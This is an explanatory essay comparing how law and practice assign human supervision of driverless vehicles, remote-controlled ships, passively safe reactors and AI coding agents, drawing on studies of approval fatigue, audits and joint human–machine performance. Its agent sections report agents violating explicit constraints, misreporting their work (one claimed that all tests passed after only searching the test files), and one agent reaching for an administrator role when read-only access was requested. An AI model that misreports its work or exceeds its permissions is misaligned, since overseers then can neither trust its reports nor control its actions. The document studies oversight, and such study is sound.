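German law has allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas since 28 July 2021, but a natural person has to provide "technical supervision" and be able to intervene in an emergency, as Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren* explains. A company therefore cannot name itself or its software as the supervisor.

The Road Traffic Act defines the technical supervisor as the person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue by itself. For instance, a van stopped behind a fallen tree might propose crossing a solid line to get past. The supervisor must assess the proposal and may approve it only if the vehicle's data is good enough to judge by and the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would put people at risk, much as the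 robotaxi companies promise theirs will.

The supervisor also has to switch off the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, assess the vehicle's reports about its own condition, and contact any passengers after it has brought itself to a safe stop. All of these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. The Act requires the vehicle to drive without permanent monitoring by the supervisor, so a supervisor who is not watching when it hits a cyclist has not necessarily neglected a duty, although one who ignores its warning for five minutes probably has.

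Under the Act, the technical supervisor does not become the driver by approving a manoeuvre. But in cars that still need a driver, a person who activates a highly automated driving function counts as the driver even while not steering, according to the text that Haufe reproduces.

Most of the remaining duties fall on the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and ensure that someone carries out the technical supervision. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that the law focuses on keepers instead of drivers, and that a private person could hardly fulfil a keeper's duties. The government apparently agreed, since it assumed in its 2021 Bundestag bill that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future.

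The Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, but Germany's 2022 implementing ordinance requires supervisors to have an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a relevant field, as well as training and a driving licence. These requirements suit interpreting fault reports better than judging traffic. An engineer may understand why a lidar sensor has failed but be no better than a bus driver at predicting what a crowd outside a school will do.

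The trade association Bitkom wants to lighten some of the other duties. In February 2026, it criticised the requirements for a full inspection every 90 days and a test drive during the pre-departure check. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. Self-diagnosis can reasonably replace checks for faults it is known to detect, such as low tyre pressure. But a test drive can also reveal a fault that the software has missed and therefore cannot report to the supervisor.

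### A master who may be ashore

In 2023, a working group of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, agreed that a human master should be responsible for every autonomous ship, whatever its level of autonomy. The master may not need to be aboard, depending on the ship's technology and whether anyone else is aboard, but must have the means to intervene when necessary.

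These principles underlie the IMO's code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). The code provides for remote operations centres, from which people can operate some or all of a ship's functions. Under the timetable the IMO set in 2025, a voluntary version was due for adoption in May 2026. A mandatory version is to follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032, after shipowners and governments have gained experience with the voluntary one.

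Under SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, a master who learns of people in distress and is able to help must go to their assistance. A remote master can divert the ship and pass on messages, but an uncrewed ship may have no way of lifting survivors out of the water. The convention also forbids the owner from preventing the master from taking any decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety. This protection would matter even more to a remote master who works in the same office as their manager.

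In one of the clearest requirements for continuous watching in any of these fields, the collision regulations say every vessel must "at all times" keep a proper look-out by sight and hearing, as well as by all other available means. For a ship with no crew, this raises the question of whether cameras and microphones can count as sight and hearing, and whether a person has to follow what they record. A remote master who has to watch the sea as closely as an officer on the bridge would can hardly look after several ships. Letting software keep the look-out and call the master would make several ships feasible, but the master would start each call without having followed the situation.

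The master of a ship usually has more time to respond than a remote assistant for a car. Two ships six nautical miles apart and heading towards each other at 15 knots each will meet in 12 minutes. A master who needs three minutes to understand the traffic still has nine left, although a large ship also needs time to turn. In a crowded strait there would be much less time, and one master might face two encounters at once.

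The 2023 principles allow a ship to have different masters during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any time. This makes the handover between two remote centres important, because without it each could assume that the other is in charge. The principles do not specify how many ships one master may have.

Qualifications are another difficulty. Masters hold certificates under an international convention on seafarers' training that covers only people serving on board, so a remote master needs either an extension of the old certificate or a new one. Masters learn how a ship behaves in heavy weather through years at sea, and this is hard to learn from a screen. But the centre will eventually have to rely on masters who have never worked on a crewed ship, just as Bainbridge expected automated plants to run out of former manual operators.

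### Reactors that need no help

US rules for conventional nuclear plants require a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. The rules also set a minimum number of operators based on the number of reactors and control rooms. Each operator must pass an examination and obtain an individual licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Some newer reactor designs are meant to stay safe after an accident without human action, for example because heat escapes through the reactor vessel without pumps. Part 53, a licensing framework for new reactors that the NRC proposed in October 2024, includes a different kind of operator for such plants. Under the proposed text, a plant can use these operators only if it can keep radiation doses within the limits without human action, and if credible human errors cannot disable the safety features it relies on. The second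 condition is needed because operators can still make mistakes, such as closing the wrong valve, even when the plant doesn't need them to act.

The NRC calls these people "generally licensed reactor operators". The regulation itself licenses anyone who meets its conditions, so they do not apply for individual licences. The company that runs the plant trains and examines them under a programme that the NRC approves. This moves much of the work of certifying operators from the NRC to the company, though the NRC can still inspect the programme and take action against an individual.

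The operators must be able to receive data about the plant, shut down the reactor from wherever they are, send staff to the site and carry out their part of the emergency plan. The wording allows a control room far from the reactor. Someone must be responsible for the plant at all times, but the safety case does not depend on how quickly that person reacts. Response time would therefore be a poor main measure of these operators' performance. Better measures would be whether they notice data that contradicts the safety analysis, report it, and avoid interfering with working safety features.

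An operator can be useful at a plant even if no human action is necessary. The safety analysis covers only events that somebody thought of. An operator may also be able to prevent costly damage that would not harm the public, and emergency services need someone to talk to. These reasons justify having a competent person in charge, but they don't show that this person must watch a display continuously.

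Part 53 replaces the fixed staffing table with a plan that each company has to justify. The NRC had already accepted this approach in one case in 2021, when it approved a plan by the reactor designer NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, after NuScale had tested crews in a simulator. The three operators work as a crew, so the average of four reactors per person does not mean that one operator alone could run four.

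### How the rules compare

The table summarises the four roles, using the 2024 proposal for Part 53 and the IMO's 2023 principles for ships.

| | Drones, US Part 108 | Road vehicles, Germany | Ships, IMO | Self-reliant reactors, US Part 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The company, with an operations supervisor in charge | The keeper; the technical supervisor for specific duties | A human master, aboard or ashore | The plant's licence holder; operators for their own conduct |
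| What to watch | The flights, if the manufacturer requires a coordinator | Signals and proposals from the vehicle | The ship and its surroundings, with a look-out at all times | Plant data, with the ability to shut down |
| How many per person | The manufacturer's ratio, and no more than is safe | No fixed number | No fixed number of ships; one master per ship at a time | No fixed number; the company justifies its staffing |
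| Qualification | Company training and five hours on the model | Technical qualification, training and driving licence | Not settled by the 2023 principles | Company training and examination under an approved programme |

The drone proposal moves responsibility furthest from the individual, as the law would no longer recognise a pilot. Germany has also replaced the driver with a company in most respects, but keeps a named person for decisions in traffic. A Bundestag (2026) research paper describes the technical supervisor as a new party who can be liable, alongside the keeper, who is liable for damage even when not at fault. The IMO, by contrast, has kept the master, who may work from an office. Part 53 keeps the operator, but the employer takes over much of the regulator's role in deciding who is fit for the job.

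None of the four sets a simple number of machines per person. This is sensible because fan-out depends so much on the machine, the setting and the number of colleagues available, but somebody then has to produce evidence for each case. Without it, a company may discover only after an accident that it has broken a rule such as "no more than can be safely managed". Emergency simulations like those proposed for robotaxis could supply that evidence, and before approving a ratio, a regulator could require that the machines be able to wait safely for the slowest answer.

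The rules differ most in how much watching they require of people. Germany's law best fits the evidence on vigilance, because it makes the vehicle responsible for alerting the supervisor. But a vehicle that drives past a school bus without detecting a problem will not send an alert. The look-out rule at sea covers that gap in principle by requiring a person or system to keep watching. Part 108 is the least clear about how much watching it requires. A coordinator who "directly oversees" 20 drones could be watching them all continuously, checking each in turn or waiting for an alarm, and a lawyer could later argue that any of these was the duty.

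### Blame without control

A named person may take the blame for a machine they could not really control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

The best-known example is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking down at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received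 three years' probation.

Vasquez could steer and brake, so she had some control over the car, and she was breaking Uber's rules. But her job was to watch a system that seldom needed her, alone and for hours, which is the kind of task people do badly. The National Transportation Safety Board found that her inattention was the probable cause of the crash, and that Uber had contributed by overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to address their complacency, but only Vasquez got a criminal record.

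The drone proposal could separate blame from control in another way. The operations supervisor has the authority to ground the fleet but may learn of a problem hours later. The coordinator may see it happen but have only three or four commands to choose from. The manufacturer chooses those commands and decides how many drones a coordinator can oversee. If a coordinator with 20 drones fails to stop one from hitting a house, engineers at another company may well have made the most important decisions years earlier.

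One reply is that naming a person gives them the standing to refuse. If a manager wants to send a ship into a storm or give a coordinator ten more drones, a master or supervisor who must answer for the result has a reason to object and can point to the law. When a whole company shares responsibility, everyone may assume that someone else has checked. This is a good argument for naming a person who has the power to refuse, as the master does, but not for naming a junior employee who would lose their job for refusing.

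Another reply is that the law can limit a person's duties to what they can do. The German supervisor does not have to notice a fault that the vehicle never reports, and has to approve a manoeuvre only when the data is good enough to judge it properly. The keeper must also take out liability insurance that covers the supervisor. The insurance pays for damage, but the supervisor could still face criminal punishment. A court would have to decide whether a supervisor who approved a bad manoeuvre after eight seconds was careless or had too little time, so the records should include what was on the screen and how many other vehicles were waiting.

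Britain has taken this approach further with its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into effect in 2027. While an approved self-driving feature is in use, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. They can still be responsible for other things, such as insurance, and must take over when the car properly signals them to. For journeys without such a person, the Act provides for licensed operators.

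Moving responsibility to a company also has limits. A company can pay a fine and carry on, and it can write a manual that makes each employee responsible for everything that might go wrong. Regulators can reduce this risk by matching each duty to the person or company that controls the outcome. A coordinator should answer for ignoring an alarm, the operator for giving that coordinator too many drones, and the manufacturer for an alarm that never sounded. Accidents will often involve all three, so investigators would have to examine the staffing records and the design of the controls as closely as the actions of the last person to use them.

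## Overseeing software agents

A software agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions by itself, such as editing files or running commands, until it finishes a task or gets stuck. Overseeing one is a less clearly defined job than supervising vehicles, ships or reactors. For example, a German technical supervisor approves or refuses a single manoeuvre, while a programmer who returns to an agent after an hour may find changes to thirty files and usually has to work out alone which to check.

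### How the job differs from overseeing a vehicle

A task like "Make the website easier to use" has no clear end, unlike driving a car to an address without hitting anything or breaking the law. People may also change their minds about what they want while the agent is working. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened when twelve people used an agent that operates a web browser.

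A vehicle's remote assistant sees camera images, but a programmer overseeing an agent mostly reads text, much of it written by the agent itself, including the plan and the final report. The only independent record is a log of the agent's actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, reports and logs from thousands of real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a final report with four claims. On average, the reports referred to only about 9% of the actions. Any readable summary has to leave out most actions, but some reports were also misleading. One agent reported that all tests had passed when the log showed that it had only searched the test files.

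Finally, the user of a software agent is often also its overseer. In a robotaxi service, the passenger wants to arrive, and a separate employee handles the car's requests for guidance. A programmer who wants a finished feature also has to check it, so careful checking delays the feature.

Software has some advantages for an overseer. Programmers can usually test a change before customers see it and undo it if it is wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions appeared irreversible.

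### One task from start to finish

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers identified four kinds of oversight: configuring the agent beforehand, planning with it, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. To see how these fit together, suppose a developer asks an agent to build a feature that lets library members renew their loans online.

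Before the request, the developer configures the agent by writing a file of standing instructions about the library's software and a list of forbidden commands, such as deleting loan records. One interviewee called the instruction file their most important asset and constantly improved it, while another just used the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did anyway.

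*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 38% of them, the agent had violated an explicit constraint, and in 23% it had misreported its own work. These figures leave out errors that nobody noticed. Because agents sometimes violate explicit constraints, a written instruction not to delete loan records is much weaker protection than an account that has no permission to delete them.

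In joint planning, the agent proposes to add a renewal button, count each member's renewals and write some tests. The developer notices that the plan lets members renew a book that someone else has reserved. A librarian would rule this out without being told, but the agent may not. Interviewees found it hard to judge how much they had to spell out. They divided large tasks into small pieces they could test separately, and one sometimes wrote the most important lines of code himself to show the agent what he wanted.

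The developer could then monitor the agent as it worked, but the interviewees rarely did. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. When they noticed a problem, correcting the agent midway was unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people skipped monitoring because they assigned small tasks that the agent finished quickly. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and agents now do much longer jobs, so monitoring may matter more.

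Interviewees discussed later review more than any other kind of oversight. The developer reads the changed lines, runs the tests and tries out the renewal button. This is harder than reviewing one's own code. One interviewee spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to make a change as small as a different font size. If the developer finds a mistake and the agent fixes it, the developer has to review the code again, because the agent may have changed something else. Some interviewees put in this effort only when the stakes justified it. One read every line of code for serious systems, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

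### Four shortcuts

The interviewees coped with the volume of work by taking shortcuts. They treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know well.

Relying on the plan is risky because agents often depart from it. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A developer who checks the library agent's report against its plan could therefore find that the two match even though the agent never added the reservation rule. However, developers were no more likely to later change an agent's code when it had strayed from its plan, so many departures may have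 been harmless or even sensible.

Passing tests show only that the code works in the cases they cover. If the agent tests renewing an ordinary loan but never a reserved one, every test can pass even though the feature is wrong. One interviewee argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the customer wanted. But to write such tests, someone would have to think of the reservation rule, and the agent and its user may have missed it.

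Skimming can reveal large errors but not small ones. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' trials, the agent logged that it had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with twelve other people. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

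Trusting agents in unfamiliar areas is the hardest shortcut to avoid. One interviewee shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same question and felt safer if the answers agreed. Comparing answers helps if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but if they are built on similar models, both may misunderstand the question in the same way.

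### Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer

The four kinds of oversight describe when people check an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead classifies agents by the user's role while the agent works. Its example is a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. The first two columns of the table are based on the paper, and the last two give its implications for catching mistakes.

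| User's role | How the work is done | What the user can catch | What the user may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and leads the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises sources on request | A wrong turn, before the agent goes any further | An important finding that a summary leaves out |
| Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over at any time | Invented references or an endless search | Errors in the parts the agent did alone |
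| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes | A poor research question or an unreliable source | Errors between consultations |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs a password or permission | A risky action that the agent presents for approval | A risky action that the agent treats as routine |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its log or shut it down | An obvious and lasting problem | A subtle error, or a harmful action that takes a second |

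Feng and colleagues stress that the user's role is a design choice. Designers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or safely let a simple one work alone on a narrow task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls on more autonomous agents.

The approver's role depends heavily on how well the agent recognises which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues also worry that users will approve requests without thinking, and that an agent with harmful goals could exploit this. An observer has the opposite problem, because the agent never consults them. The emergency switch stops everything, so using it to correct one bad source would also discard the rest of the work in progress.

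The scheme leaves out what happens after the agent finishes, which matters a great deal in programming. Two users with the same role can have very different power to prevent harm. Someone who only observes a coding agent can still reject its work before customers use it, but someone who observes an agent that sends emails cannot take them back.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by first running it without help, then increasing user involvement until it completes enough of its tasks. This would show how much help the agent needs to succeed, but not whether a typical user would notice when it had failed.

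### What users do in practice

When Anthropic published its study of agent autonomy in February 2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work that an agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent. Users who approve every command in advance have little reason to interrupt, whereas those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. They may also notice more by following the agent's general direction than by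 reading fifty separate requests, so fewer approvals need not mean less oversight.

The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Experienced users may simply give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who dislike an agent probably stop using it well before their 750th session, so the most experienced group is not typical. Interruptions also have many causes. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Above all, a count of interruptions leaves out errors that users failed to notice.

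Newer data suggest that most correction happens after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they objected to the agent's work or reported a failure in about 46%. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted almost an hour, which is a long time for a developer to watch continuously.

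Developers are also leaving more of the coding to agents. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all of the code the developer kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. An automatic scanner found that this code introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote themselves. Lighter review may be one reason, though the two kinds of sessions probably also involved different tasks.

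### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that people engage more with a plan, which gives them something to judge, than with a single command.

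The 97% figure alone does not show that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. To find out how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The company replaced one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

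Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier that blocks actions it classes as destructive or irreversible. It stopped 937 of the commands (89%). Testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. If human and classifier mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

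These results should be read with caution because Anthropic sells the product and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose. The drop over the session may be partly a selection effect, because people who approve everything without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands each side blocked, so readers cannot calculate d'. The software does seem selective in practice, since Gusto, a company that uses it, reports a blocked action in only about 10% of sessions.

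Even so, the gap between 14% and 89% is too large to explain away easily. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for individuals and small teams. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

### Does oversight erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight "degrades the overseer" in ways beyond fatigue. An agent produces more text than its user can read, so the user starts to rely on habit. The user also loses skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned plant operators would.

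Mitchell and colleagues add a concern about training, since developers use people's approvals to improve their models. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for writing that way. The agents' mistakes would then be harder to notice, and users' approvals would be even less informative.

The evidence is strongest for the loss of attention. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to fix most of the silent defects. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other fields. It includes an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues also cite programmers' own accounts of losing focus. None of this shows that a year of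 using agents makes a programmer worse at finding bugs, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the training problem only as a potential one.

Skill does seem to matter. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When a session ran into trouble, experts in the subject still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices also gave up much more often. Losing such expertise would therefore be harmful, but the study does not show that using an agent causes the loss. Part of the link between expertise and success may also come from the method, because Anthropic's model rated expertise from the conversation, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user.

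A convincing test would follow programmers for a year or more, randomly assign some of them to do part of their work without AI, and compare how many planted defects each group caught. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for shorter experiments that vary when an agent asks for approval and what it shows the user, then measure how many errors people detect and how tired of approving they become.

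Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is fair, but the rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that some people do adapt, at least by finding a way to oversee agents that suits them better than approving every command.

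Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers of agents could add deliberate friction at important moments, for example by having users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. They could also group related actions for a single review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly work without AI, and test them with seeded faults. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is a form of surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance. If users had to answer a question for every action, they would probably start answering without thinking, so designers should save friction for a few important decisions.

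### Setting limits and auditing samples

Alternatively, people could set an agent's limits in advance and later audit a sample of the results, while software checks each action as it happens. People would not be expected to follow the agent's routine work. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since their remedies include limits on autonomy, automated checks and audits. They differ mainly in how much effort they would put into keeping the user engaged while the agent is running.

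For routine commands, the evidence favours the automated check. Besides the experiment, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

A check for dangerous commands cannot replace a review of the finished work. It may stop an agent from deleting a library's loan records, but it would not block the agent from adding a renewal button that ignores reservations, because no single command in that task is dangerous. Only someone who knows how the library is supposed to work can see the mistake.

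Limits work best when software enforces them. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch. It would have been safer if the agent's account had lacked permission to assign such a role, because preventing the mistake would not have depended on the check.

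A more basic limitation of random audits is that they miss most individual mistakes. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes a week, 1% of them are seriously wrong, and an expert reviews 50 at random. The chance that the sample includes any of the ten bad changes is only about 40%. Several months of audits would give a reasonable estimate of how often the agents fail, but about 95% of the bad changes would go unreviewed. The company should therefore have someone review every change that affects payments or personal data, and use random samples for the rest. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

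This arrangement needs fewer overseers, but they must be skilled. An auditor who no longer writes code may lose the ability to judge it, so regular coding practice without AI is a sensible precaution, even though the evidence for long-term loss of skill is weak. Half a day every two weeks would take about 5% of the auditor's time. The developer who asked for a change should not audit it, because that person usually wants to see it finished.

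## Measuring what people and machine achieve together

A good coding agent and skilled auditors often do no better together than the better of the two would alone, because the auditors miss the same errors as the agent or reject code that was fine. A company that uses both therefore has to measure joint performance, the result that people and machine achieve together, as well as testing each separately.

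### Why two good scores don't add up

Suppose software searches 100 drone images for a missing hiker and judges 90 correctly. A person who judges the same images separately gets 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 72 images and both are wrong on 2. The software alone is right on 18, and the person alone is right on 8.

Now the person sees the software's answers and makes the final decisions. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would get 98 right. But a person who wrongly overrules the software on 4 of the 18 images, and rightly overrules it on 3 of the 8, gets 89, which is worse than the software's own score. In general,

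gain over the machine alone = P(machine wrong, final decision right) − P(machine right, final decision wrong)

In the example this is 3% − 4%, a loss of one percentage point. The separate scores could not have predicted this loss, because they don't show which images the person and the software each get wrong, or which answer the person accepts when they disagree. If the person misjudged all ten images the software misjudged, checking could only add errors, even though the separate scores would still be 90 and 80.

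Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions under which a person and a machine together outperform either alone. They sort cases into eight patterns, according to whether the person's own judgement, the machine's answer and the final decision were right. Success depends on how well each identifies and corrects the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which a machine that is much better than the person can discourage them from correcting it. However, people who rely too readily on a machine can still improve on it if the two make different mistakes.

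Because people and AI systems make different mistakes, combining them can also improve accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone. A supervisor who sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion probably loses some of this benefit, because their mistakes are then more likely to match the machine's.

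### Five classes of metric

*A metric taxonomy for supervisory control of unmanned vehicles* makes the similar point that how well an uncrewed vehicle performs does not show how well its operator performs, or the reverse. Researchers at MIT's Humans and Automation Laboratory therefore grouped measures into five classes, which they describe in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*. The examples in the table apply the classes to the search drone described earlier.

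| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness | How well the team achieves its goal | Whether the team finds the hiker, and how soon |
| Machine efficiency | The machine's actions and decisions | Share of visible people that the software detects |
| Human efficiency | The operator's actions and decisions | Time and errors in reviewing doubtful images |
| Precursors of human behaviour | States and attitudes that influence what the operator does | Situation awareness, workload, trust in the drone |
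| Collaboration | How well people and machines work with each other | Whether the drone sends useful images when the operator has time to review them |

Collaboration includes cooperation among the people and among the machines, so two drones that search the same hillside by mistake would score badly on it. The researchers recommend using at least one metric from each class. If a team fails to find a hiker, the other four classes can help explain why. They also help after a success, because a poor search may look effective if the hiker walks out of the forest unaided.

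More metrics are not always better, because each one takes time and money to collect. When the researchers reviewed their laboratory's large experiments, they found they had measured mission effectiveness and human behaviour fairly consistently but had neglected collaboration and how operators divided their attention. They had also often collected several metrics that gave much the same information, and they admitted to favouring popular metrics that were easy to gather.

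### A test with two to eight robots

An earlier experiment shows why dividing attention needs its own measure. Crandall and Cummings tested three classes of metric: how efficiently an operator deals with a robot, how well the robot performs when left alone, and how well the operator divides attention among robots. Twelve people, ten of them students, each completed six eight-minute sessions with teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots.

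The robots had to collect objects from an unfamiliar maze. The operator chose a robot, gave it a destination and could change its path. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map, a task that simulated identifying something on video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze when time ran out.

Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average. The number increased with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Robot losses rose noticeably between four and six robots. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the true fan-out was between four and six.

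They then checked whether the two fan-out formulas would have predicted this. The table shows the average times per cycle and the fan-out that each formula gives for them. (The paper puts the first prediction at 2.45, but its own average times give 2.2.)

| Robots in the team | Interaction time | Neglect time | Waiting time | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
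| 2 | 18 s | 22 s | 9 s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 17 s | 37 s | 27 s | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 16 s | 45 s | 45 s | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 16 s | 52 s | 68 s | 4.3 | 1.6 |

Neither formula worked well. The simple one gave very different answers depending on which team the researchers had observed, and its answer was in the right range only for the eight-robot team. Including waiting times made the predictions consistent but much too low. A third method, based on how well the robots performed at each stage, could also predict a team's score, but its predicted scores leveled off too early.

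As the team grew from two to eight robots, operators dealt with each robot slightly faster, and each robot seemed able to work alone for more than twice as long. But the robots' software was the same throughout, and in the largest team each robot spent half its time waiting for help. Someone who looked only at how fast the operators were and how long the robots worked alone would wrongly conclude that both the people and the robots had improved.

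Neglect time rose partly because of how the researchers measured it. They stopped timing when a robot reached its destination or when the operator returned to it, whichever came first. With only two robots, operators often returned early. Neglect time, which seemed to describe the robot, therefore also depended on how busy the operator was.

Operators who took longer to find cities on the map tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.72), so a better map might have improved the results. The experiment used twelve people and one invented task, so its exact figures will not apply to real fleets. But it is a good reason to measure waiting time directly before putting one person in charge of more machines.

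### Machine alone, person alone, both together

To find out what a person contributes, researchers need to compare the combined performance of person and machine with that of the machine alone. Many experiments compare it only with that of the person alone, which can be very misleading. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which doctors made diagnoses with or without the language model GPT-4. Those with the model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, so the model seemed to make almost no difference. The same account reports that the model alone scored 92%. The useful question was why the doctors gained so little from a model that scored so much higher than they did.

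*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It expresses differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to allow comparison across tasks. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the stronger of the two alone (g = −0.23). Compared with the stronger of the two, combinations did worse on average in tasks that involved making decisions and better in tasks that involved creating content. They also tended to do better when people were stronger than the AI, and worse when the AI was stronger.

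Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and there was some reason to think the losses would disappear. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. But a much larger update covering only generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found that combinations still beat people alone (g = 0.53) and still did worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). The margin of error for the second figure (−0.52 to −0.18) includes the 2024 result, so it does not show that the losses have grown.

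The update also suggests that dividing the work could help. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when they did not. Experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so the division may not be the cause. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the finding fits the arithmetic of the hiker example, since someone who works on a different part of the task has fewer chances to overrule a correct answer.

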